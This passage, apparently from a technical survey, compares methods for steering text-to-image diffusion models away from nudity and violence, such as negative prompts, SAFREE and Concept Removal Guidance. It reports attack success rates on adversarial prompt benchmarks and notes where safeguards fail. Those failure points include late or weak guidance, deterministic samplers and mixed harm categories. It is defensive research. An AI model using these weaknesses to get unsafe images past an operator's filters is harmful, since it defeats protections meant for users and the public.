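Ban and colleagues also varied when negative prompting started and counted how many steps it took to remove an object. In one example, removal took about 10 steps when they started at step 1 and about four when they started at step 6. The object was gone by around step 10 in both runs, so the first five steps of negative prompting contributed almost nothing. Starting after step 11 did not remove the object at all.

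They settled on steps 5 to 15 and compared applying the negative prompt only in this window with applying it throughout. The test used 1,000 prompts from each of six caption datasets, with five seeds per prompt and GPT-4V as judge. The object was removed in 54 percent of cases with the window and 63 percent with the full run. (The results table's caption gives these in the opposite order, but the table's relative success rate of 85 percent fits only the order given here.) But GPT-4V judged the window's pictures closer to the originals in about 83 percent of comparisons.

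Ban and colleagues wanted to delete an object and keep the rest of the picture, but an operator using negative prompts as a safeguard would usually accept a changed background to avoid a forbidden image. On these figures, the full run is therefore the better choice, although it still left the object in more than a third of the pictures. It also avoids reverse activation, which depends on withdrawing the negative prompt early. The riskiest schedule is a short burst at the beginning, because it can distort the layout and might introduce the content the prompt names. Ban and colleagues' examples were everyday objects, however, and nobody has shown that a brief early "nudity" prompt makes a harmless request produce nudity.

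Later papers also treat the first steps as a special case, but they handle them differently. *MAMBO-G* (2025) studied ordinary guidance and found that the push at the first step is nearly the same for every random seed, because there is no image yet for it to depend on. Pushing hard in that shared direction can move the sample away from realistic images, so the method starts with weak guidance and strengthens it as structure forms. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (2026) uses negative prompts from the start but changes their wording during the run. It instructs a language model to write one for each stage of a 50-step run, with terms such as "extra subjects" for steps 0 to 2, "fused bodies" for steps 3 to 6 and "blurry" from step 11 onwards.

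Safety-Guided Flow, by contrast, found that repelling samples from unsafe reference images worked better earlier in the run. When Kim, Kim and Park moved a fixed-length window of repulsion later, attack success rose on all three sets of nudity prompts. This does not directly contradict Ban and colleagues, because repulsion from reference images depends on distance and does not require a word to be matched to part of the image first. SAFREE was also editing the prompt at the same time. And the test prompts called for nudity from the start, which gave the repulsion something to act on in the early steps, unlike in the reverse-activation example.

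### Results on nudity and violence

Choi and colleagues measured how well a plain negative prompt works as a safeguard. Their prompt contained seven terms for nudity and sexual content and was applied at a fixed strength throughout sampling. They classified the images using NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6. The table shows attack success rates, and CLIP scores for harmless COCO captions, first without and then with the negative prompt.

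| Generator | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 85.4% → 33.8% | 65.5% → 18.3% | 94.9% → 45.3% | 31.10 → 30.49 |
| SDXL | 74.8% → 20.5% | 49.3% → 14.1% | 44.0% → 6.4% | 32.13 → 31.71 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 67.5% → 13.9% | 54.2% → 20.4% | 48.6% → 9.0% | 31.90 → 31.72 |

The negative prompt removed at least half of the successful attacks in every case, and usually much more. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it also did better than SAFREE on all the nudity tests. The results depended on the sampler, though. When Choi and colleagues replaced the random sampler for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a deterministic one, attack success on MMA-Diffusion rose from 45.3 to 59.8 percent.

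Violence was harder to suppress with negative prompts. The negative prompt "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded" reduced attack success on three versions of the Ring-A-Bell test from 96–99% to 63–76%, as measured by the Q16 classifier. A list of objects may describe violence poorly, because a picture can be violent without containing any of them.

Harmless pictures also changed. Choi and colleagues computed FID against the unmodified generator's own images, so zero would mean no change, and got 51.74 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. A fixed negative prompt subtracts its term at every step, whether or not the picture contains anything unwanted.

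The damage to other styles can be hard to judge. In a test with "Van Gogh" as the unwanted style, thirty participants recognised the style in 38 percent of the pictures meant to have it, down from 84 percent, and were still as good at identifying four other painters. GPT-4o, given a similar task, became worse at identifying the other painters, with accuracy falling from 90 to 74 percent.

### Models with few steps or built-in guidance

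Many fast generators have no obvious place for a negative prompt. Developers make them by distillation, which trains a model to produce in one to eight steps what a slower model produces in dozens. FLUX Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo are examples. Guo and Du explain that such models normally run with the user's prompt alone and no amplification. This leaves no second prediction for a negative prompt to replace. A single prediction corresponds to a guidance scale of 1, where the negative prompt drops out of the formula.

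Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues (2025) note in *Normalized Attention Guidance* that FLUX Dev, which they ran with 25 steps, also lacks ordinary guidance, so a small number of steps isn't the only cause. Black Forest Labs, the developer of the newer FLUX.2, says on its help page *Does FLUX.2 support Negative Prompting?* (updated June 2026) that the model does not. It recommends describing what should appear, for example "empty street, deserted scene" instead of "no people". This is reasonable advice for a user with a particular picture in mind, but it helps an operator less, because the operator would need a suitable replacement for every forbidden thing a user might request.

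Forcing a second prediction into a fast model can also damage the image. With 50 steps, the two predictions stay similar because each step changes the image only slightly. Chen and colleagues found that after one coarse step they already show very different pictures, and subtracting one from the other produces severe artifacts. Nguyen and colleagues tested a small set of prompts, such as "A photo of a person" with "male" as the negative prompt, and counted how often the unwanted feature was absent. One-step FLUX Schnell omitted it in 44 percent of images with no negative prompt and in none with the ordinary subtraction. With four steps, it omitted the feature in 23 percent of images with no negative prompt and in 30 percent with the subtraction.

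Their solution, NASA, moves the subtraction inside the network. In a cross-attention layer, each image patch gathers information from the words of the prompt. NASA calculates the layer's output for each prompt and subtracts a fraction of the negative prompt's output before the network has produced a picture. This raised the removal rate for FLUX Schnell to 99 percent with one step and 100 percent with four. Chen and colleagues found NASA unstable on the same model, even at low strength. Their own version limits the size of the change and then blends the result with the original output, but they mainly measured picture quality, using "Low resolution, blurry" as the negative prompt.

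### Value Sign Flip

Guo and Du took the idea further with Value Sign Flip. In attention, each word has a key, which determines how well it matches an image patch, and a value, which is the information it contributes. The method puts the words of both prompts into one list and reverses the sign of the negative prompt's values:

$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(K^+\oplus K^-)^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)\bigl(V^+\oplus -\alpha V^-\bigr)$$

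Here $Q$ represents the image patches, $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values, $d$ is the length of a key, $\oplus$ joins two lists, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the negative prompt. The softmax turns the matches into weights that add up to 1. Because the keys keep their sign, a patch that resembles the unwanted content matches the negative words strongly and is pushed strongly away from that content, while a patch of, say, empty sky matches them weakly and changes little. In a street scene with "umbrella" as the negative prompt, the matches at steps 4 and 5 were strongest above people's heads, where umbrellas appeared when $\alpha$ was zero.

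Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX process image patches and words in one shared sequence, so the reversed values would also disturb the user's prompt. Guo and Du therefore keep two copies of the negative prompt. Only the image patches can attend to the copy with reversed values, and the other copy carries the meaning of the words from layer to layer.

Value Sign Flip was tested on 200 prompt pairs that asked for objects without an essential part, with two seeds per pair and a vision-language model as judge. The score for leaving the part out was 0.195 without a negative prompt, 0.300 with an ordinary negative prompt on a 28-step model, and 0.380 with the NASA method. Value Sign Flip scored 0.420 at a setting that preserved quality and 0.545 at a stronger one, which reduced the score for following the rest of the prompt from 0.990 to 0.870. Value Sign Flip took about three seconds per image, while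 generating an image and then removing the part with a separate editing model took 55 seconds and scored 0.488.

NASA's score here is far below the 97 to 100 percent that Nguyen and colleagues reported for four-step models. The prompts were harder, and Guo and Du had to rebuild the method because its code was not public. Human raters checked only 20 images per method, but their ranking was similar at the top, with 0.55 for the quality setting of Value Sign Flip and at most 0.25 for the competing methods. Generating bicycles without wheels is a demanding test of removal, but it provides little evidence of how the method would handle prompts designed to produce nudity.

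### Velocity editing

*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* did test safety, and it replaces the unwanted words with a classifier. The paper argues that most existing methods depend on many small corrections adding up. With four steps, a small correction achieves too little and a large one spoils the picture. The method instead calculates how the velocity would change if the sampler produced only safe images, which is the conditioning target from the previous section. The estimated change is

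$$\Delta v = \frac{t}{1-t}\cdot\frac{\nabla g(\hat x_0)}{1-g(\hat x_0)}$$

Here $t$ runs from 1 for pure noise to 0 for the finished image, and $g$ is the classifier's probability that the predicted clean image $\hat x_0$ is unsafe. The velocity points from image to noise, so adding the gradient of $g$ to it makes the finished image safer. The correction grows as $g$ approaches 1 and nearly vanishes when the classifier is confident that the image is safe. The first factor equals 1 at $t=0.5$ and 19 at $t=0.95$. It is infinite at $t=1$, where sampling begins, so the method has to cap it.

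In the main experiments, a CLIP-based nudity detector supplied the gradient and NudeNet evaluated the results. On a four-step model distilled from FLUX, attack success fell from 70.9 to 15.2 percent on Ring-A-Bell and from 41.7 to 7.5 percent on MMA-Diffusion. Safety-Guided Flow, with its settings retuned for few steps, lowered attack success only to 65.8 and 33.0 percent on the same model. FID and CLIP score on harmless captions hardly changed, partly because a filter skips the correction when the prompt doesn't resemble a list of unsafe terms.

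On an eight-step version of FLUX, leaving the first step uncorrected raised attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 26.6 to 58.2 percent. Ban and colleagues recommend waiting for the picture to take shape in a 30-step run, but a fast sampler can't do this because one step out of eight covers about as much of the run as their first four.

Without the filter, the correction increased the time per image on the eight-step model from 0.95 to 2.16 seconds. The correction covers only what its classifier recognises. With a separate classifier for violence, attack success on the four-step model fell from 80.8 to 49.6 percent, a much smaller improvement than for nudity. The tests did not include self-harm, hate symbols or generators outside the FLUX family.

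## Negative guidance that responds to the image

Weakening a fixed negative prompt alters harmless images less but lets more unsafe ones through. Matching the conditioning target instead requires guidance that gets stronger as the posterior, the probability that the image being generated is unsafe, increases. The diffusion model can act as its own classifier to estimate the posterior, so no outside classifier is needed.

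### The classifier inside the generator

A caption that fits the image usually makes the network's noise prediction more accurate. Comparing the network's predictions with and without the word "nudity" therefore gives evidence about whether the image contains nudity. *Your Diffusion Model Is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier* (Li et al., 2023) uses such comparisons to classify images, and *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* applies the idea during sampling.

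The detector uses the same implicit classifier as classifier-free guidance. Guidance moves the image along the difference between two predictions, whereas the detector checks which prediction fits the image better. Neither needs safety labels or extra training, but both depend on what the generator has learned to associate with the words. For this reason, Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data, since the generator might then be unable to recognise what it should avoid. However, their method worked even better on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered out sexual images before training, than on the unfiltered version 1.4.

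### Choosing which values to push

Safe Latent Diffusion was an early attempt to make negative guidance depend on the image. It uses one fixed text of 20 terms, from "hate" and "harassment" to "brutality" and "cruelty", for every request. At each step, the network predicts noise for the empty prompt, the user's prompt $c$ and the unsafe text $c^-$, and the sampler combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(c) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) - \mu\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(c^-) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\bigr)\bigr]$$

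The noisy image $x_t$ is left out of the notation here. The strength $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent:

$$\mu = \begin{cases}\min\bigl(1,\;a\,|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_\theta(c^-)|\bigr) & \text{if } \epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_\theta(c^-) < b\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

(The paper's equation has a maximum in place of the minimum, but its text describes a cap at 1.) The threshold $b$ determines which numbers the method corrects, and $a$ sets how quickly the strength reaches its cap. The published settings for $a$ range from 200 to 5,000, so a difference of 0.005 is always enough to reach the cap, and in practice $\mu$ is usually either 0 or 1.

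In the earlier pixel example, the predictions were 0.2 for the empty prompt, 0.5 for the user's prompt and 0.4 for the unwanted text. The difference between the last two, 0.1, is above the medium setting's threshold of 0.01, so the method leaves the guided prediction at 2.45. At the maximum setting, the threshold is 1, so the switch is on and the prediction falls to 0.95, compared with 1.15 for the ordinary negative prompt. The switch compares single numbers, so the method never estimates whether the whole picture is unsafe.

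The sampler applies no correction during a warm-up period, so that the composition can form first. The warm-up lasts 15 steps at the weak setting, 10 at medium, 7 at strong and 0 at maximum. The method also keeps a running average of past corrections, called momentum, and adds part of it to each new one. Momentum builds up during the warm-up, so the method corrects content that formed early more strongly once the warm-up ends. The medium setting tended to cover nude figures with something like a bikini, and the two stronger settings with something closer to a dress.

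Schramowski and colleagues tested the method on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts collected from real users. Only 1.5 percent of the prompts contained toxic language, yet Q16 or NudeNet flagged 39 percent of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them. The method's four settings, from weakest to strongest, lowered this to 29, 19, 13 and 9 percent. An ordinary negative prompt with the same unsafe text lowered it to 18 percent, so the method did better only at its two strongest settings. The 9 percent result is also about as low as this test can measure, because Q16 wrongly flags acceptable images at about that rate.

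FID on harmless captions rose from 14.43 to 18.76 at the maximum setting. In a user study, participants rated its images as good as or better than the originals in about 64 percent of judgments. That figure includes ties, so it does not show that people preferred the safer images.

### Changing the prompt instead

*SAFREE* (Yoon, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which many later papers use as a baseline, works mainly on the text. It turns a list of unsafe phrases into vectors and treats all combinations of those vectors as an unsafe subspace. It then removes each word of the user's prompt in turn and measures how far the average of the remaining words' vectors lies from that subspace. If removing a word increases the distance noticeably, the word was pulling the prompt towards unsafe content. SAFREE subtracts the unsafe part of that word's vector and keeps the result within the space spanned by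 the prompt's own words.

The number of sampling steps that use the edited prompt depends on how much the edit changed the prompt. With the published constant, the formula gives 5 steps if the prompt is unchanged and 7 if the edited prompt's embedding is at a right angle to the original's. Another component weakens some large-scale features in the network when the edited prompt has strengthened them. These decisions depend on the prompt and don't use the posterior, so two random seeds for the same prompt get the same edit even if only one of them is producing an unsafe picture.

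In Yoon and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE reduced attack success on Ring-A-Bell from 83.1 to 11.4 percent, while the CLIP score on harmless captions fell only from 31.3 to 31.1. On MMA-Diffusion, whose prompts avoid explicit words, attack success fell only from 95.7 to 58.5 percent. Later papers report much higher attack success on Ring-A-Bell for SAFREE, between 27.8 and 52.6 percent, partly because they use different selections of prompts. SAFREE's figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing it with other methods in the same table.

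### Strength from the posterior

*Dynamic Negative Guidance* derives the strength of the push from the conditioning target. Let $p$, without a subscript, stand for the posterior. The target weights each noisy image by $1-p$, so its score is the ordinary score plus the gradient of $\log(1-p)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\log(1-p) = -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla\log p$$

The second step uses the fact that $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. The last factor, $\nabla\log p$, is the gradient of the implicit classifier, which is the difference between the scores with and without the unwanted text. Written with noise predictions, the rule becomes

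$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing) - \lambda_0\,\frac{p}{1-p}\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(c^-) - \epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\bigr]$$

Here $\lambda_0$ is an overall scale, and setting it to 1 gives the conditioning target. The direction is the same as for a negative prompt, but the strength now depends on the image. The safe denoiser has the same factor.

| Posterior $p$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
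|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength $p/(1-p)$ | 0.01 | 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Strength if the estimate of $p$ is 0.005 too high | 0.015 | 1.02 | 9.5 | 199 |

Under this formula, the fixed removal strength of 6.5 in the earlier example would be correct only if the posterior were about 0.87 at every step of every picture.

In a one-dimensional test with several clusters, where the posterior can be calculated exactly, the new rule sampled the wanted clusters just as well as guidance towards them did. The negative prompt missed the target distribution completely. The paper cautions that this failure may be less severe in the many dimensions of a real image.

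### Tracking the posterior

A real generator does not supply $p$ directly, so the method updates an estimate at every step. The random sampler calculates a mean for the next noisy image and adds fresh noise around it. The unwanted text gives a different mean, $\mu^-$, from the mean $\mu$ without it. If the next image lands closer to $\mu^-$, the posterior rises:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p_{\text{old}} - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Bigl(\|x_{t-1}-\mu^-\|^2 - \|x_{t-1}-\mu\|^2\Bigr)$$

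Here $\sigma$ is the size of the fresh noise. For a single pixel with $\mu = 0.80$, $\mu^- = 0.76$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, a posterior of 0.100 rises to 0.113 if the new value is 0.75 and falls to 0.076 if it is 0.85. A latent has thousands of values, and their contributions add up.

The evidence is lopsided because a model trained only on cats makes large errors when it denoises a truck, whereas a general model denoises both well. An acceptable image therefore lowers the posterior sharply, while an unwanted one raises it only a little. To compensate, the method multiplies the evidence by a constant below 1, called the temperature, adds a small upward bias, and keeps the posterior between a minimum and a maximum. With these adjustments, the estimate would not be an exact probability even if the network were perfect.

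The guidance strength at each step also depends on a posterior that the sampler can calculate only after taking the previous step. The sampler starts with an assumed value for this posterior, usually a low one, so the guidance becomes strong only once unwanted content has begun to form. This protects harmless images, but it is nearly the reverse of the early guidance that worked best in the experiments with unsafe reference images.

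The main tests removed one class from generators trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). A second model, trained only on the unwanted class, supplied the negative prediction. On CIFAR-10, separate experiments removed airplanes, cars, birds and cats. When each method was set to leave very few unwanted images, the dynamic rule kept the remaining classes better balanced than a negative prompt or Safe Latent Diffusion did, and its FID was lower in all four cases. The MNIST results were similar.

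The test on Stable Diffusion 2 was much smaller. It used five prompts that were likely to produce certain objects without naming them, such as an English breakfast, which usually includes eggs. Each prompt had one related negative prompt ("eggs, sausages") and one unrelated one ("view of skyline"). With the unrelated text, the dynamic strength fell towards zero and the picture hardly changed, whereas the ordinary negative prompt altered details such as a teacup. With the related text, both methods changed the pictures by similar amounts. The researchers measured only how much the pictures changed, and acknowledge that they did not use an object detector to check whether the eggs had gone. The test included no unsafe content, and the researchers leave a larger prompt set, FID and more general settings to future work.

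### Errors near certainty

Choi and colleagues object that the factor $p/(1-p)$ magnifies errors when the posterior is close to 1. As the bottom row of the table above shows, an error of 0.005 hardly matters at a posterior of 0.5 but doubles the strength at 0.99. Limiting the posterior prevents extreme values but also limits the push when the image is most clearly unsafe.

Their other objection concerns the meaning of the posterior. On MNIST, "not a seven" means one of nine other digits, but in open-ended text-to-image generation, "not nudity" covers almost everything, and the generator has no single prediction for it. They found that the estimated posterior rarely came close to 1 in this setting, so the guidance stayed weak. Raising the overall scale from 1 to 10 did not help, and attack success on P4D rose from 51.7 to 64.2 percent.

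Raising the temperature, which makes the estimate react more strongly to evidence, did help. A temperature of 1.5 reduced attack success on P4D to 22.5 percent, but harmless images often became blurred or oversaturated. Capping the strength at 50 instead of 100 reduced this damage, but attack success on MMA-Diffusion rose from 13.9 to 39.1 percent. A strength of 50 corresponds to a posterior of 0.98, so much of the protection at this temperature came from posteriors above 0.98, where errors matter most.

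Their remedy, Concept Removal Guidance, replaces the probability with a presence score. In simplified form, the score at one step is

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_\theta(\varnothing)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_\theta(c)-\epsilon_\theta(c^-)\|^2$$

The score at each step is high when the prediction for the user's prompt is far from the prediction for an empty prompt and close to the prediction for the unwanted text. The full score averages this quantity over earlier steps and adds a term based on the predicted clean image. If the full score is at or below a threshold, the sampler leaves the prediction unchanged. Otherwise, it finds the smallest change that would bring the score down to the threshold, then multiplies that change by a constant above 1 for extra safety.

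Suppose a picture has only two values, and the network predicts noise of (0, 0) for the empty prompt, (1, 0) for the unwanted text and (0.8, 0.6) for the user's prompt. The score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. With a threshold of zero, the smallest correction that brings the score down to the threshold lowers the first value from 0.8 to 0.5 and leaves the second unchanged. If a harmless prompt gives a prediction of (0.1, 0.9), the score is −0.8 and no correction is made. The correction is proportional to the excess over the threshold, so a small error in the score causes only a small error in the correction.

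Choi and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using NudeNet to detect nudity. The middle columns show attack success rates, with a range for the three versions of Ring-A-Bell. The last two columns show results for harmless captions, where FID compares the images with those from the unmodified generator.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | P4D | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
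|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5–92.6% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% | 31.10 | – |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 68.5–80.0% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% | 29.31 | 62.59 |
| SAFREE | 36.8–52.6% | 52.9% | 27.5% | 61.1% | 31.11 | 55.79 |
| Fixed negative prompt | 16.8–21.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% | 30.49 | 51.74 |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 20.0–22.1% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 13.9% | 30.79 | 55.97 |
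| Concept Removal Guidance | 1.1–2.1% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 16.4% | 30.85 | 36.05 |

Concept Removal Guidance had the lowest attack success on every set except MMA-Diffusion. Its much lower FID probably comes from the threshold, which leaves many harmless predictions unchanged, whereas the dynamic rule always changes them at least slightly. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the dynamic rule, because Choi and colleagues reimplemented it with a different approximation for combining prompts and ran it at a temperature of 1.5, although the original method assumes a value below 1.

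The advantage also held for violence, where Q16 flagged 25 to 30 percent of images under Concept Removal Guidance and 35 to 40 percent under the dynamic rule. When the methods were used to remove Van Gogh's style, human participants recognised it in 26 percent of the pictures meant to have it under Concept Removal Guidance and 30 percent under the dynamic rule. They correctly identified other painters in 82 percent of cases under Concept Removal Guidance, compared with 72 percent under the dynamic rule. The method still depends on an operator choosing good negative terms. Choi and colleagues add that the score measures the presence of those terms and shouldn't be used to judge whether an image is harmful.

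### Kinds of harm that pull in different directions

Safe Latent Diffusion was designed to improve on negative prompts, so its weak results are surprising. Its long list of unsafe terms may partly explain them. In *When Safety Collides*, Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different parts of the list. They used 500 prompts for sexual content and 500 for violence, and counted the images a detector flagged.

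| Unsafe text | Sexual prompts | Violence prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| All seven categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

Naming only sexual content almost eliminated it, but naming all seven categories left nearly half the images unsafe. The researchers compared the directions in which the separate categories push the noise prediction. Some overlapped, others were nearly opposite, and the pattern changed during sampling. A combined text produces a single direction in which opposing pushes partly cancel. For example, if one category pushes a value up by 1 and another pushes it down by 0.8, the average push is only 0.1.

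The table also suggests that steering away from hate can increase sexual content, from 67.2 to 72.4 percent. The evidence for this is weaker than for cancellation. The supplement to *When Safety Collides* reports a similar increase with SAFREE, to 72.6 percent, but almost none with a more detailed list of terms and a slight decrease on Stable Diffusion 3. The loss from combining categories appeared in all these variations. For example, sexual content on Stable Diffusion 3 fell to 7.8 percent with the matching category, but only to 18.2 percent with all seven.

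Xiang and colleagues propose choosing one category at each step. The network makes a separate prediction for every category, and the sampler measures the angle between each category's direction and the direction of the user's prompt. It then runs Safe Latent Diffusion with only the closest category. With seven categories, this takes nine predictions per step instead of three. If an image combines nudity and violence, the sampler corrects for only one of them at each step, although the choice can change between steps.

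On T2VSafetyBench, a collection of prompts for several kinds of harm, the share of flagged images fell from 25.2 to 9.8 percent. On I2P it fell from 12.7 to 10.2 percent, and FID on harmless captions hardly changed. Part of the gain on T2VSafetyBench depends on wording, because replacing the terms with synonyms lowered the rate for ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion to 14.8 percent, compared with 10.6 percent for the new version. Letting GPT-4o choose the category once from the prompt gave 12.3 percent on T2VSafetyBench, nearly as good as choosing at every step. On Unsafe Diffusion, another prompt set, the single choice gave 20.1 percent, worse than both choosing at every step (9.8 percent) and the ordinary method (15.7 percent). A single choice can be wrong when the prompt is ambiguous, and the sampler cannot correct it later.

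### Separating the target from the correction

Even with the right category, most of these methods use the same unsafe text to name what to avoid, assess whether the image contains it, set the direction of the correction and determine how long the correction lasts. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) argues that this works when unsafe content is explicit, but becomes unreliable when the unsafe content overlaps with content the user legitimately wants.

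In a beach scene with a swimmer, the prediction for "nudity" may resemble the prediction for the swimmer because both involve bare skin. If the sampler treats this resemblance as evidence of nudity, it pushes away from all bare skin and may spoil the swimmer's arms and legs along with anything that breaks the policy. Lowering the guidance strength would protect the swimmer but would also let through a nude figure. The operator's policy has to stay the same, but the other three decisions should depend on the image. The evidence changes as the image forms, the correction should preserve what the user asked for, and the timing depends on whether the correction is still useful.

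The method adds a controller to an existing safeguard such as Safe Latent Diffusion or SAFREE. At each step, the controller uses the safeguard's noise predictions to form one direction for the unsafe content and another for the user's prompt. For each possible correction, it measures how well the correction matches the unsafe evidence, how compatible it is with the prompt, how much the two overlap and how much of the image it affects. The controller can then apply the full correction, remove part of the overlap with the prompt before applying it, or leave the original safeguard to act alone. Any added correction begins to fade after 72 percent of the sampling steps.

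The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with Safety-Guided Flow as the main baseline. FID here compares the images with a reference set, so the values differ from those in Choi and colleagues' table.

| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 29.28 | 36.47 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 22.8% | 35.3% | 29.7% | 28.13 | 36.83 |
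| with Decoupled Safety Control | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 28.65 | 32.68 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 30.98 | 25.29 |
| with Safety-Guided Flow | 5.1% | 16.4% | 42.3% | 30.36 | 23.73 |
| with Decoupled Safety Control | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 30.36 | 20.95 |

On the 79 Ring-A-Bell prompts, the fall from 48.1 to 8.9 percent is a drop from 38 flagged images to 7. The last two rows differ by only two images on that set, and the much larger MMA-Diffusion set gives firmer evidence. Five doctoral students also rated the MMA-Diffusion images without knowing which method had made them. They judged 13.1 percent unsafe for SAFREE with the controller and 47.9 percent for SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow, a wider gap than in NudeNet's results. The controller added 0.158 seconds to SAFREE's 4.938 seconds per image.

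Replacing any one stage of the controller with SAFREE's default behaviour raised attack success on MMA-Diffusion from 16.7 percent to between 39.4 and 49.2 percent, so every stage contributes. Replacing the control of strength and timing caused the largest increase. However, the controller also adds a second correction to the one SAFREE already makes, and these experiments don't include a simple extra correction of equal strength for comparison. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the added strength rather than from better choices by the controller.

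The gains were smaller across seven kinds of harm in the CoPro prompt collection. Adding the controller to SAFREE reduced the average share of inappropriate images from 15.3 to 8.8 percent according to Q16, but only from 13.0 to 10.7 percent according to human raters. The paper does not compare its method with Concept Removal Guidance, which needs no underlying safeguard. On MMA-Diffusion, Choi and colleagues reported 16.4 percent for Concept Removal Guidance, close to the controller's 16.7 percent with SAFREE. Both papers also report similar rates for SAFREE alone on that set, 61.1 and 60.1 percent, so this comparison is more reliable than most across papers.

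## Classifier guidance with a safety classifier

The methods in the previous section mostly detect unwanted content by comparing the generator's own noise predictions, so they depend on what the generator associates with a list of words. A separate classifier can instead detect the content in the image itself. NudeNet, for example, can find exposed body parts whether or not the prompt mentions them, which Na and colleagues partly credit for their good results on adversarial nudity prompts. Steering with such a classifier requires the gradient of its safety score, which is the direction in which a small change to the image raises the score fastest.

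### From Bayes' rule to a push

Let $o=1$ mean that the finished image is safe. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a noisy image, given the prompt $c$ and a safe outcome, is

$$p_t(x_t\mid c,o=1) = \frac{p_t(x_t\mid c)\;p_t(o=1\mid x_t,c)}{p(o=1\mid c)}$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The denominator doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears from the gradient. With $S$ again standing for the score, this gives

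$$S(x_t\mid c,o=1) = S(x_t\mid c) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(o=1\mid x_t,c)$$

The generator already supplies the first term. The second is the gradient of a classifier that looks at the noisy image and estimates the probability of a safe result. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, used this sum to steer a large image generator towards chosen classes, and OpenAI later used classifier guidance in DALL·E 3. Written for safety and in terms of noise predictions, their rule is

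$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c) - s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p_\phi(o=1\mid x_t)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the classifier's weights and $s$ is the guidance scale. In the earlier pixel example, classifier-free guidance gave a noise prediction of 2.45 and a predicted clean value of −0.84, nearly black. Suppose that brightening the noisy pixel raises the log-probability of safety at a rate of 0.5. With $s=1$, the noise prediction falls by 0.6 × 0.5 to 2.15, and the clean value rises to −0.61. With $s=10$, the clean value would be 1.41, which is brighter than white.

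A negative prompt steers generation by running the diffusion network again on the unwanted words. Classifier guidance instead uses the gradient of a safety classifier, which may never have processed a prompt, and this gradient can reflect any visual property the classifier measures. But the operator needs access to the classifier's internals to compute it.

The choice of gradient also matters. If $q$ is the probability that the image is unsafe, raising $\log(1-q)$ leads to the conditioning target, while lowering $\log q$ leads to $p/q^\lambda$, the same target as a negative prompt. At $q=0.01$, the gradient for lowering $\log q$ is 99 times as strong as the gradient for raising $\log(1-q)$, although the image is almost certainly safe. Several of the systems below lower $\log q$ or something close to it, and most of them use a threshold to avoid changing such images.

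Dhariwal and Nichol found that a guidance scale of 1, the theoretically correct value, was too weak. With an unconditional generator, their classifier gave the finished images a probability of about 50 percent for the intended class, yet the images didn't look like that class. A scale of 10 raised the probability to nearly 100 percent and made the class recognisable. FID improved from 33.0 to 12.0, while recall, which measures variety, fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Raising a classifier's score does not always change what people see, and Ho and Salimans compare classifier guidance to an adversarial attack on the classifier.

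### Classifiers trained on noisy images

Ordinary moderation classifiers are trained on clean images, but the sampler has only noisy images for most of the run. Bansal, Chu and colleagues report in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) that a clean-image classifier gives no meaningful guidance on noisy inputs. One solution is to train a classifier on images with added noise and give it the noise level as an extra input. Dhariwal and Nichol did this, using half of a diffusion network's architecture as the classifier.

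Training a classifier for a simple task can require little human labelling. In *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023) tried to stop a generator of handwritten digits from drawing sevens with a crossbar. One person labelled about 100 images in under two minutes and found 10 crossed sevens. A single noise-aware classifier trained on this data reduced the share of crossed sevens from 11.9 to 1.3 percent. Multiplying the scores of five classifiers, so that one low score made the product low, reduced it to 0.6 percent.

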